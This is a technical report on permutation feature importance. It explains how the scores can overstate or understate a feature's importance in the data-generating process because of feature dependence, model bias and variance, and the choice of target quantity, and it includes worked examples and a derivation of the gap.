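# When permutation feature importance overestimates or underestimates a feature's true importance in the data-generating process

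## How permutation importance is computed and why it is read as a fact about the data

Permutation feature importance measures how much a prediction model relies on one of its inputs. Suppose a model predicts heart disease (the target) from a patient's age, blood pressure and other measurements (the features). To score blood pressure, an analyst shuffles the blood pressure column, so that patients receive one another's readings, and measures how much the model's prediction error rises. The more the error rises, the more the model relies on blood pressure.

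The method works with any kind of model and requires no retraining. Many scientists use it to learn about the data-generating process, the joint probability distribution of features and target from which the data come, rather than about the model itself. But because the score is computed on a model, it can overestimate or underestimate a feature's importance in that process, depending on what errors the model makes, how much the model changes from one training sample to the next, and how strongly the features depend on one another.

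### The procedure

The analyst splits the data, trains the model on one part and holds the other part back. The rest follows the outline in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the user guide of a Python library for machine learning:

1. Predict the target for every held-out row and record the average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions.
2. Shuffle one feature's column across the held-out rows. Leave all other columns, and the target, as they were.
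3. Predict again with the same model and record the new average loss.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

The guide uses a performance score instead of a loss, so it subtracts the shuffled score from the original one. In its example, a linear model of diabetes progression reaches an R² (the share of the target's variance that the model accounts for) of 0.356 on held-out patients. Across 30 shuffles of body mass index, R² falls by an average of 0.176, with a standard deviation of 0.048.

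Held-out rows matter because a flexible model can partly memorise its training rows, which makes its loss on them too low. Averaging over shuffles makes the result depend less on any one random draw.

With unlimited held-out data the procedure would arrive at a fixed number, which Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for feature importance, write as

PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f̂(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f̂(X))]

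Here Y is the target, X the full set of features, f̂ the model and L the loss. Xⱼ is the feature under study, X̃ⱼ is its shuffled replacement, and X₋ⱼ is all the other features. E is the expected value, the average over the whole population. Both terms use the same f̂ and differ only in the inputs it receives.

Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows, which leaves some rows out of each tree's training. Breiman shuffled one variable's values in those left-out rows, ran the rows through the trees again and reported the percentage increase in misclassifications. On the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, shuffling one of 16 votes tripled the error in predicting party membership, and a forest that used this vote alone did about as well as one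 that used all 16.

In Breiman's diabetes data, the variable with the second-highest score added almost nothing to the top one. A forest with the top variable alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding the second reduced it only to 29.4%. Breiman attributed this to overlapping information. If two variables are identical, a forest picks each about equally often, and shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, even though the forest needs only one of them. Breiman thus documented, when he introduced the method, that a model can rely on a variable that adds little to the others.

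Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend the measure from random forests to any prediction model and call it model reliance. They define it as a ratio, so a value of 2 means the loss doubles when the feature becomes uninformative, and note that a difference could be used instead. They pair each row with the feature value of every other row and average the loss over all the pairs, whereas Breiman used one random permutation.

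### The true function and the fitted model

The true function f(x) = E[Y | X = x] gives the expected target at each combination of feature values x. The learner I is the training procedure, for example a random forest with fixed settings. It turns a training sample D into a fitted model f̂ = I(D), the function used for prediction, and a different sample gives a somewhat different model. Under squared loss, L(y, ŷ) = (y − ŷ)², where y is the outcome and ŷ is the prediction, no prediction function has a lower expected loss than f.

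A fitted model f̂ can differ from f because of bias or variance. Model bias, b(x) = E[f̂(x)] − f(x), is the systematic error at a point x, where the expectation is over training samples. A learner that only fits straight lines has bias wherever f is curved. Model variance, v(x) = Var[f̂(x)], is how much the prediction at x varies across training samples. Single decision trees have high variance because a slightly different sample can produce a very different tree. Both b and v depend on x, so a model that is accurate where data are plentiful can be erratic where they are sparse.

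### Two ways to shuffle

Plain shuffling, also called marginal shuffling, replaces a feature's values with draws from its overall distribution. This breaks the feature's link to the target, as intended, but also its links to all the other features. For example, shuffling the weight column of a data set that includes infants may give a two-metre man a weight of four kilograms (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023, *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*). *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) uses the term "impossible data" and mentions children who are retired. The model still returns a prediction for such a row, and that prediction counts towards the score. Statisticians call it extrapolation when a model predicts at feature combinations that are rare or absent in its training data.

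Conditional shuffling draws the replacement value from the feature's distribution given the other features. For example, a tall man's weight is replaced with the weight of another tall man. This preserves the joint distribution of the features and removes only the information that weight carries beyond height and the other features, so the score measures what the feature adds to the others.

The analyst doesn't know the conditional distribution and has to approximate it. Burk and colleagues list several ways to do this. Assuming that all features are jointly normal is fast but restricts the method to continuous features. Conditional inference trees and adversarial random forests, two tree-based methods, make weaker assumptions and can handle categorical features, though the forests take more computation. Another option is to use knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features built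 to preserve their dependence. In one of their examples, Molnar and colleagues use a simpler method for continuous features. They predict the feature from the others, then add a prediction error drawn at random from those observed.

### Two correlated features

An artificial example shows what the two kinds of shuffling do to the inputs. Let X1 and X2 be standard normal features with correlation 0.9, and let Y = X1 + ε, where ε is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The true function is f(x) = x1. X2 predicts Y quite well on its own because it is correlated with X1, but it is called a null feature because it adds no information about Y once X1 is known.

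In the original data, the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of 0.45, and only 2.5% of pairs lie more than 1 apart. Marginal shuffling of either feature raises the standard deviation to 1.41 and the share of pairs more than 1 apart to 48%. The share more than 2 apart rises from about eight in a million to 16%. The pair (1.5, 1.5) is nearly two billion times as likely as (1.5, −1.5) in the original data, but the two are equally likely after shuffling.

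Hooker and Mentch (2019) plotted almost the same situation in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They trained a random forest on 200 points, with Y equal to X1 plus a little noise and features uniform between 0 and 1 with a dependence parameter of 0.9. The training points lie close to the diagonal of the unit square, but the shuffled points fill the square, so a good part of the importance score comes from corners where the forest had almost no training data.

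Conditional shuffling draws each new X2 from its distribution given X1 = x1, which is normal with mean 0.9·x1 and variance 0.19. The new pairs therefore stay in the same narrow diagonal band as the original pairs and avoid the corners.

### From score to finding

In the handbook chapter *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) show how easily an importance score is read as a fact about the world. They train a random forest on 80% of a data set of 270 patients with 13 features and compute permutation importance on the remaining 20%. Shuffling the number of major vessels visible under fluoroscopy, an X-ray technique, raises the classification error the most, by around 87%. The type of chest pain and the result of a thallium stress test rank next. They then remark that it is medically reasonable for narrowed or blocked coronary arteries to indicate heart disease,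 and that the same holds for the other two features.

That is very likely true. But it is a conclusion about cardiology drawn from one forest's error rate, and the inference is supported by agreement with what doctors already believe, which doesn't help when a score is surprising. The same chapter includes a warning that scores can mislead when features are highly correlated.

It is reasonable to want permutation importance to describe the data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that in many scenarios analysts want reliable inference about the data-generating process more than an account of a model's internals. They imagine a data scientist with 731 days of bicycle rental records and a random forest that reaches an R² of 0.90 on test data. She computes permutation importance and also refit importance, which is the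 rise in error when she retrains the model without the feature. The two rankings differ, and she cannot tell which feature matters most in the data-generating process. Ewald and colleagues also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners chose among explanation methods largely by publication year or by whether the output matched their intuition.

There is also a respectable argument for reading importance scores as facts about the data. A model that predicts nearly as well as possible presumably resembles f, so its importance scores should resemble those of f. Fisher and colleagues put this carefully, writing that one may hope a variable is as important to some well-performing models as it is to the underlying process. The scikit-learn documentation, by contrast, warns that the score reflects only a feature's importance for a particular model, not its intrinsic predictive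 value.

### Four quantities under one name

The confusion arises partly because "the permutation importance of X1" can mean four different things. Molnar and colleagues (2021, preprint) ordered them from the data-generating process to the number the analyst computes.

| Quantity | Name in the literature | What it describes | What separates it from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| True permutation importance | DGP-PFI | the true function f | |
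| Expected importance over fitted models | learner-PFI | the learner, averaged over training samples | bias |
| Importance of one fitted model | model-PFI | a single f̂ | variance |
| Estimate | estimated PFI | a single f̂ on a finite test set | Monte Carlo error |

The first row is the formula for PFIⱼ with f in place of f̂. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) uses the same definition for marginal shuffling. A feature's true importance can be defined in other ways, but this definition has the advantage that it differs from the usual score only in the function used.

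For the two correlated features, the model f(x) = x1 has an expected squared loss of 1, all of it from noise. Marginally shuffling X1 changes the prediction error to X1 + ε − X̃1, a sum of three independent terms with variance 1 each. The loss rises to 3, so the true importance is 2 for X1 and 0 for X2, which f ignores.

A learner that fits linear models might produce f̂(x) = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 from one training sample and f̂(x) = 1.1·x1 − 0.1·x2 from another. Both are close to f. The importance of X1 is 1.64 in the first model and 2.40 in the second, and that spread is the variance in the chain. Molnar and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a decision tree that never splits on a feature assigns it an importance of exactly zero, while a tree trained on a slightly different sample might assign it a nonzero importance. The importance of X2 is 0.018 in both linear models. These errors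 are small, but they have the same sign and so do not cancel, even though the two models' coefficients average exactly to those of f. A learner can therefore have the bias in the chain, which concerns the importance score, without the model bias b(x).

The estimates also have Monte Carlo error. Even if an analyst knew f, estimates of the importance of X1 from 100 test rows would scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. More shuffles would not remove this scatter, because the 100 rows are a random draw. The heart disease result belongs in the last row of the table because it comes from one forest and a test set of 54 patients, where one more misclassification changes the error rate by almost two percentage points.

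The importance in the first row cannot be measured directly in any real application, since an analyst who knew f would not need a model. To estimate importance in the data-generating process, Burk and colleagues suggest approximating f with the strongest learner available, searching over many model types and settings or combining several models. They concede that in practice this is very similar to measuring feature importance for a learner, the second row.

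## What a feature's true importance could mean

An importance score can be too high or too low only relative to a target. The obvious target is the permutation importance of the true function f under marginal shuffling, but other quantities could equally be called "true" importance, and in the running example they differ by a factor of ten. An analyst who compares a score with the wrong target will mistake a difference in definition for an error in the model.

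Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, recommend first choosing which importance quantity to target, then estimating it, and finally controlling false findings. They object to defining importance on a fitted model, because the meaning of importance then depends on that model's errors.

### Three targets

The following targets all use squared loss and the true function, so no fitted model enters.

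- **Marginal permutation importance** is the rise in the expected loss of f under marginal shuffling.
- **Conditional permutation importance** is the same rise under conditional shuffling.
- **The total Sobol index** is the rise in expected loss when the feature is gone altogether and the best prediction from the others, f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ) = E[Y | X₋ⱼ = x₋ⱼ], takes the place of f.

The total Sobol index comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a system's inputs contributes to uncertainty in its output. It equals E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)], the variance of f that remains when one knows all the other features. This is the explained variance lost by dropping the feature. Many authors divide the index by Var(Y), which turns it into a drop in R², but this report uses the unnormalised version. A perfect learner's refit importance would equal this unnormalised index.

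In the running example, f has a loss of 1, and marginal shuffling of X1 raises it to 3. Under conditional shuffling, the old and new values of X1 vary independently around 0.9·x2, each with variance 0.19. Their difference has variance 0.38, so the loss rises from 1 to 1.38. Without X1, the best prediction is 0.9·x2. This differs from X1 with variance 0.19, so the loss is 1.19.

| Target | Loss of f | Loss after the change to X1 | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
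|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation importance | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 1 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 1 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

X2 has zero importance on every target because f does not depend on it. X1 is the only feature in f, but removing it lowers R² only from 0.5 to 0.405 because X2 provides most of the same information.

Conditional permutation importance is exactly twice the total Sobol index, both in this example and in general under squared loss. Conditional shuffling gives f a random wrong value, whereas removing the feature leaves the average prediction, so shuffling adds the same variance a second time. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove the equality, as do Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. The two measures have the same target but different scales, so a conditional score must be halved before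 it is compared with a refit score.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues list seven expressions for the total Sobol index. Other authors had sorted some of these into separate families of methods. The first of the seven, as printed, has Y where it should have f(X), which adds the noise variance and would give 1.19 for X1 instead of 0.19.

### How dependence enters the marginal target

For one class of functions the marginal target has a very simple form. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, consider additive functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), in which each feature makes its own contribution whatever the others are. They prove that the marginal permutation importance of Xⱼ is

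2·Var(fⱼ(Xⱼ)).

Shuffling Xⱼ leaves every other contribution unchanged, so the prediction changes by fⱼ(Xⱼ) − fⱼ(X̃ⱼ). These two terms are independent and have the same variance, so their difference has twice the variance of fⱼ(Xⱼ), which explains the factor of 2. If f is linear with coefficient αⱼ, the importance is 2·αⱼ²·Var(Xⱼ), which gives 2 for X1 and 0 for X2.

If the coefficients are held fixed, the correlation between features doesn't affect the marginal target. The formula doesn't contain it, so X1 would have an importance of 2 at a correlation of 0, 0.9 or 0.99. Correlation does affect the target if each feature's correlation with the outcome is held fixed instead, as Gregorutti and colleagues do. For two standardised normal features that both have correlation τ with the outcome and correlation c with each other, the coefficients are τ/(1 + c), so the importance of each is 2·(τ/(1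 + c))².

If τ = 0.6, each of the two features has an importance of 0.72 when they are uncorrelated and 0.20 when c = 0.9. A third feature, independent of both and with a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, has an importance of 0.32, so it ranks last in the uncorrelated case and first in the correlated one. The true function itself puts less weight on each feature in a correlated pair, so the change in ranking involves no model error, and a low score for such a feature does not prove underestimation.

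For functions that need not be additive, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, split the marginal target into three non-negative terms:

- the total Sobol index, E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)]
- the marginal total Sobol index, E[Var(f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ) | X₋ⱼ)], which is the same quantity computed on the shuffled inputs
- a dependence term, E[(E[f(X) | X₋ⱼ] − E[f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ) | X₋ⱼ])²], which measures how far shuffling moves the average prediction.

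With the other features held fixed, the predictions before and after shuffling are independent, so their expected squared difference is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means. Averaging this over the other features proves the split.

For X1, the total Sobol index is 0.19. The shuffled X̃1 ignores X2 and keeps its full variance, so the marginal total Sobol index is 1. The average prediction given x2 moves from 0.9·x2 to 0, which makes the dependence term 0.81. The sum is 0.19 + 1 + 0.81 = 2, as it should be. Repeating the calculation at other correlations shows why the total stays put:

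| Correlation of X1 and X2 | Total Sobol index | Marginal total Sobol index | Dependence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 |

The dependence term increases by the same amount that correlation reduces the total Sobol index. For additive functions, the two always add up to the marginal total Sobol index.

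This balance does not hold when features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose f(x) = x1·x2, with the same two normal features. At a correlation of 0, the three terms for X1 are 1, 1 and 0, and the marginal target is 2. At a correlation of 0.9, the terms are 0.19, 1 and 2.43, and the target is 3.62. X1 is now much easier to do without, yet its marginal importance has nearly doubled. This example supports Bénard and colleagues, who find no clear interpretation of the dependence term as a measure of importance.

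They also found that random forest packages don't all estimate the same sum. As the training sample grows, the scores from scikit-learn and the R package ranger approach the sum of all three terms. One option in another R package, randomForestSRC, averages the predictions of many trees, each with its own shuffle, before computing the loss. This averaging removes the marginal total Sobol index from the sum. The score for X1 then approaches 1 instead of 2, and neither value is an error.

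### A small set of predictors or a full ranking

Bénard and colleagues distinguish two reasons for measuring importance. Some analysts want a small set of features that predicts as well as possible. Others want to find and rank every influential feature, so experts in the field can investigate them. If two influential features are strongly correlated, the first group should drop one of them and the second should keep both.

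The total Sobol index suits the search for a small set of features because it measures how much R² falls when a feature is left out. In the pair with τ = 0.6 and c = 0.9, both features together reach an R² of 0.379 and either alone reaches 0.36, so each has an index of only 0.019. An analyst who drops both features because both values are low loses the full 0.379. She has to recompute after dropping one, because the other's index then rises to 0.36. For this reason, Gregorutti and colleagues rank the features again after every removal, which in their simulations selected better sets than a single ranking at the start.

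The marginal target works well for ranking all the features as long as f is additive. It then reflects the variance of each feature's own contribution, regardless of how well other features could replace it, and is 0 for features that f ignores. When dependent features interact, the dependence term distorts the ranking. Bénard and colleagues point to Shapley effects as an alternative. A feature's Shapley effect is the average gain in explained variance from adding it, over all possible orders of adding the features.

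In the running example, X1 gains 1 if it enters first and 0.19 if it enters after X2, an average of 0.595. X2 gains 0.81 if it enters first and 0 if it enters after X1, an average of 0.405. X2 therefore receives about two fifths of the explained variance even though it is a null feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this disqualifying. They require, at a minimum, that any importance measure give a feature a score of zero exactly when it adds nothing to the others. All three targets in the table above meet this requirement under standard assumptions about the noise.

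Du and colleagues take the opposite view of shared information. They grant that conditional measures are right for selecting features, deciding which ones to pay for, and compression. But when several genes or clinical measurements reflect one underlying signal, a scientist may want to know which of them carry it, and a score of zero for X2 would hide that X2 does. Their proposed measure transforms the features into independent ones, scores those, and maps the scores back to the original features. In the running example it gives the same division as the Shapley effects, 0.595 and 0.405.

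Reyero Lobo and colleagues concede that how to treat overlap depends on the purpose. In predicting house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. Someone interested in what each contributes uniquely will want to discount both, while someone interested in how useful they are as predictors will not. But no purpose justifies estimating one quantity and reporting it as another. A score of 2 for X1 is exactly right as its marginal importance but ten times too high as the value of having X1 in the data.

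### Where the true function has no value

The marginal target depends on f at the shuffled inputs, where f may be undefined. Where the data have zero density, there are no cases from which to define an average target value. For example, the expected pension of retired six-year-olds is undefined because there are no retired six-year-olds. Molnar and colleagues therefore warn that true permutation importance may be undefined under marginal shuffling when features are strongly correlated.

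The running example escapes this problem because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere. Suppose instead that pairs whose values differ by more than 1 could not occur. Only 2.5% of the data would disappear, and f(x) = x1 would still hold for the rest, but marginal shuffling would put nearly half of the pairs where f is undefined. Extending the formula x1 to that region would give a score close to 2, but other extensions would give other scores, and we could not use data to choose between them, however much we had.

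Ewald and colleagues give an extreme example. Let X2 be an exact copy of X1, let Y be independent of both, and let all three have variance 1. All data then lie on the diagonal x1 = x2, where the functions 0 and x1 − x2 are equal and predict Y as well as any function can. Shuffling X1 leaves the loss of the first function at 1 but raises the loss of the second to 3, so the "true" importance of X1 is 0 or 2 depending on which function we choose.

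Bénard and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the features fill a hypercube, with a density that stays above some positive bound. Conditional shuffling and removal don't need this assumption, because they stay within the region where data exist. But if two features are exact copies, both score zero even when the pair completely determines the target, because neither adds information once the other is known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore assume that no feature is an exact function of the rest.

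In practice, zero density and near-zero density differ little. The true function in the running example has a value at (1.5, −1.5), but no realistic sample contains a case close enough for a learner to discover that value.

### What a score allows one to infer

Scientists often want to know only whether a feature is related to the target, not how strongly. Ewald and colleagues distinguish association on its own, association given all the other features, and association given a chosen subset of them. For example, a doctor might ask whether a biomarker is related to a disease, whether the best possible prediction requires measuring it, or whether a few cheaper biomarkers could replace it.

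The answers can differ in either direction. Let X1 and X2 be two fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them comes up heads. Neither flip on its own reveals anything about Y, but together they determine it. Conversely, X2 in the running example has a correlation of 0.64 with Y and adds nothing once one knows X1. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can inform about more than one kind of association, and they work out what each score implies and under which conditions:

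| Finding | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero marginal permutation importance | Given the target, the feature is independent of the other features | The feature is associated with the target |
| Nonzero conditional permutation importance | None on the model | The feature is associated with the target given all the others |
| Nonzero refit importance | Both models are optimal | The feature is associated with the target given all the others |
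| A model with this feature alone beats a constant prediction | Both are optimal | The feature is associated with the target |

These rules apply to exact population values. The condition for marginal importance is strict, and the running example does not meet it because X1 and X2 remain correlated among cases with the same Y.

These rules explain why permutation and refit importance ranked the features differently in the bicycle rental example. Refit importance supports the conclusion that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday each add predictive information that the other features don't provide. The top features by permutation importance may share their information with other features, or may have no association with rentals. The latter problem occurred in a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, where X1 and X2 were near copies of each other and unrelated to the target.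 A linear model with interactions learned the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, which nearly cancels on real data but not after one of the features is shuffled, so both features appeared relevant.

Scores of zero are harder to interpret. If a feature changes the spread of Y but not its average, f ignores the feature under squared loss and all three targets are 0, even though the feature carries information about Y. Ewald and colleagues can infer independence from a score of zero only for models that are optimal under cross-entropy, a loss that evaluates the whole predicted probability distribution.

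Reyero Lobo and colleagues contradict the guide on marginal permutation importance. Ewald and colleagues hold that this score relates to a feature's association with Y on its own and is unsuited to measuring its association given the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, if the noise is additive and independent of the features, the quantity this score estimates is zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to the others. Both examples above support their result. X2 has a correlation of 0.64 with Y but a marginal importance of 0. Each coin flip is independent of Y, yet shuffling it raises the loss of f from 0 to 0.5.

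The two results are compatible because they concern different functions. The rules of Ewald and colleagues have to hold for any fitted model, including one with a stray x1 − x2 term, while the theorem concerns f, which has no stray terms. Bénard and colleagues reach the same conclusion another way, by showing that if either the total Sobol index or the marginal total Sobol index is zero, so is the other. Therefore, as long as f is defined at the shuffled inputs, a nonzero marginal score for a null feature comes from an error in the fitted model or the estimate, not from the definition of the target.

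### Features that help without being associated

Some researchers reject all three targets because they can be positive for a feature that has no association with the target variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, propose that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target variable on its own. Their test case is the suppressor variable, which helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

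Suppose a sensor X1 records the signal Y plus some disturbance, and a sensor X2 records only the disturbance. X2 is independent of Y, so a model that uses it alone can do no better than chance, but X1 − X2 recovers Y exactly. For f(x) = x1 − x2, with signal and disturbance independent standard normals, the suppressor X2 has a marginal importance of 2, a conditional importance of 1 and a total Sobol index of 0.5. Wilming and colleagues derive the corresponding result for a classification problem in which the noise in the two features is correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, their formulas give a permutation importance of 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor.

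Suppressors are easy to find in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, which makes age important to the model. A reader who sees age ranked high may well conclude that the disease is more common among older people. Wilming and colleagues worry that a pathologist may look for familiar patterns in whatever a method highlights, and so confirm a belief the data don't support.

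The counterargument is that the suppressor's score is justified because X2 supplies information that no other feature contains, which is what Reyero Lobo and colleagues require of an important feature. Without X2, the best prediction of Y has an error variance of 0.5, and with X2 the error is zero. The proposed restriction would also count both coin flips as unimportant, even though they alone determine Y. Martin and Haufe (2026) share the concern about suppressors, but for this reason they concede in *cc-Shapley* that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. Wilming and colleagues list the restriction to a linear setting and to single-feature associations among the limits of their work.

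The reply seems right for prediction, but the warning about interpretation still holds. A positive score on any of the three targets shows that a feature helps predict Y when used together with the other features. Researchers who want to report that a feature is associated with the disease have to check that association directly, for instance with a model that uses only that feature.

### What a causal reading would need

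All three targets depend only on the joint distribution of the features and Y, and many causal arrangements can produce the same joint distribution. If ε is normal, the distribution that arises when X1 causes Y through Y = X1 + ε also arises when Y causes X1, with X1 = 0.5·Y plus noise of variance 0.5 and X2 = 0.9·X1 plus noise of variance 0.19. In the second case, X1 still scores 2, 0.38 and 0.19, but changing X1 by hand would not affect Y.

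König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, uses diagnosis and treatment to illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and changing it. Symptoms are excellent predictors of a disease, but only intervening on its causes can cure it. An association can even run in the opposite direction to the causal effect. In his example, mosquitoes deter tourists, yet mosquito numbers and tourism income rise together because both peak in the same season.

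Conditioning on other features can create misleading associations as well as remove them. Martin and Haufe model a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test. The reading depends on diabetes, the carbohydrates eaten and noise, while diabetes and breakfast are independent. With their numbers, a reading of 135 implies a 66% probability of diabetes after an average breakfast. The probability is over 99% after a breakfast with half the carbohydrates, and under 2% after one with 50% more. A big breakfast lowers the probability of diabetes because it offers another explanation for the high reading, but the Shapley values for individual predictions give the false impression that it protects against the disease.

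To fix this, they compute a feature's contribution as if someone had set the other features by hand instead of observing them. Breakfast then has zero importance, and its usefulness for correcting the reading counts towards glucose. The calculation requires a causal graph, which shows which variables directly influence which. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones. Algorithms can recover the graph from data in special cases, such as when relationships are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed. Otherwise it has to come from expert knowledge.

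Even this measure does not show how changing the feature under study would affect Y, because Martin and Haufe intervene only on the other features. They also discuss a measure by Jung and colleagues, who intervene on every feature. That measure gives glucose and breakfast a score of zero, which is correct for a doctor choosing a treatment but useless for diagnosis.

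## The formula for the gap between estimated and true importance

For squared loss and marginal shuffling, a short derivation based on the appendix of the 2021 preprint by Molnar and colleagues gives the exact gap between a learner's average importance score and the permutation importance of f. The gap depends only on the model bias b(x), the model variance v(x), and how shuffling changes the inputs at which they are evaluated.

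### Derivation

The data follow Y = f(X) + ε, where the noise ε averages to zero at every x. X is an ordinary input, and X̃ is the same input with Xⱼ replaced by a random draw. The test data are independent of the training sample.

On ordinary inputs, the prediction error consists of the noise, the bias, and the deviation of this particular f̂ from the average model. The products of these parts average to zero, so their squares simply add up:

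E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[ε²] + E[b(X)²] + E[v(X)]

After shuffling, the model receives X̃, but the target still belongs to X. Even f would now miss by f(X) − f(X̃), and this difference combines with the bias:

E[(Y − f̂(X̃))²] = E[ε²] + E[(f(X) − f(X̃) − b(X̃))²] + E[v(X̃)]

Subtracting the ordinary loss from the shuffled loss removes the noise and leaves the expected importance over fitted models. For f itself, b and v are zero, so the true importance is E[(f(X) − f(X̃))²]. The gap is the expected importance minus the true importance:

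gap = {E[(f(X) − f(X̃) − b(X̃))²] − E[(f(X) − f(X̃))²]} − E[b(X)²] + {E[v(X̃)] − E[v(X)]}

Molnar and colleagues call the first pair of braces the permutation loss bias, E[b(X)²] the squared model bias, and the last pair of braces the variance inflation. Because the squared model bias has a minus sign, one might conclude that bias always lowers importance. But the permutation loss bias contains another squared bias with a plus sign. Multiplying out the square and collecting like terms makes this visible:

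gap = {E[b(X̃)²] − E[b(X)²]} − 2E[(f(X) − f(X̃))·b(X̃)] + {E[v(X̃)] − E[v(X)]}

From left to right, the three parts are the squared-bias difference, the cross term and the variance inflation.

### What each part measures and which sign it can take

The squared-bias difference compares how far the average model is from f on shuffled and on ordinary inputs. It is positive when the average model extrapolates badly, and negative when the bias is concentrated at feature combinations that shuffling makes rarer. As an example of the negative case, a penalised linear model may shrink the effects of two positively correlated features that both raise the target. Its bias is then largest where both features are extreme in the same direction, which happens less often after shuffling. The difference cannot fall below −E[b(X)²].

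The cross term depends on whether the bias at the shuffled input points in the same direction as the change in f. If the average model exaggerates the feature's effect, predictions move too far when the feature changes, and the term is positive. If the average model understates the effect, the term is negative. When the feature is independent of the others, the cross term equals

2E[Cov(f(X), b(X) | X₋ⱼ)],

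where the covariance is taken over the feature's own values, with all other features fixed. A learner that flattens every effect has a negative covariance here and so underestimates importance.

The cross term is at most 2·√(true importance · E[b(X̃)²]) in absolute value. A null feature has zero true importance, so its cross term is zero whatever the bias.

Variance inflation measures how much more the fitted models disagree on shuffled inputs than on ordinary ones. It is usually positive, because training data constrain the models' predictions most where the data are plentiful. In principle it can be negative, if the models disagree most at combinations of feature values that are common in the data.

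The two linear models from the running example, 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 1.1·x1 − 0.1·x2, provide a check of the formula. If both are equally likely, only variance inflation can contribute to the gap, and it is 0.018 for each feature. This matches the models' average scores, 2.018 for X1 and 0.018 for X2.

### When the gap is zero

If the feature is independent of all the others, X̃ has the same distribution as X. The averages of b² and v are then the same on X and X̃, so the squared-bias and variance parts are zero. The cross term remains because it compares X with X̃. If the average model equals f, both bias parts are zero and only variance inflation remains.

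| Situation | Squared-bias difference | Cross term | Variance inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature independent of the others | 0 | remains | 0 |
| Average model equals f on ordinary and shuffled inputs | 0 | 0 | remains |
| Both of the above | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Null feature, dependent on the others | remains | 0 | remains |
| Null feature, independent of the others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row holds for any learner. Even a badly biased and unstable one gives an independent null feature an average score of exactly zero on held-out data. If a null feature depends on the other features, its average score may not be zero and can even be negative.

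A learner that is right on average can still produce importance scores that are wrong on average. Molnar and colleagues contrast this with partial dependence plots, which show a model's average prediction at each value of a feature. An unbiased learner gives unbiased partial dependence because averaging predictions is a linear operation, so the errors of different fitted models cancel. Squared loss is not linear, so an error of 0.1 in either direction adds 0.01 to the loss. Permutation importance depends on how much of this added loss accumulates on the permuted inputs compared with the original ones.

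In their preprint, Molnar and colleagues state the case of independent features as a corollary, together with the variance inflation that appears under dependence. In the main text of the version published in 2023, they keep only the result for conditional shuffling, where an unbiased learner has no gap to the conditional target, and move the proof to an online appendix. They still warn that an unbiased learner does not generally give unbiased importance, but they leave the formula for the excess out of the main text. In the shortened proof sketch, they also write that the variance becomes zero under conditional sampling, but only the difference between the two variances does, as they correctly state in the preprint.

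### Unbiased where there are no data

In the second row of the table, "unbiased" means that the average model equals f on shuffled inputs as well as on ordinary ones, which is a stronger condition than the word usually implies. Molnar and colleagues call this assumption critical, or even unreasonable, outside the distribution of the data, because the learner has no data there to check its predictions against the data-generating process. Testing the model on held-out data cannot reveal the problem either, since the test set comes from the same distribution as the training data.

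Even on unshuffled inputs, bias is hard to test for and has many sources. Molnar and colleagues list the choice of model class, feature selection, a training sample that is too small, and regularisation, which accepts some bias in return for lower variance. An analyst can at least compare the total error of several learners on unshuffled test data. Shuffled inputs have no observed targets, so the analyst cannot make this comparison for them.

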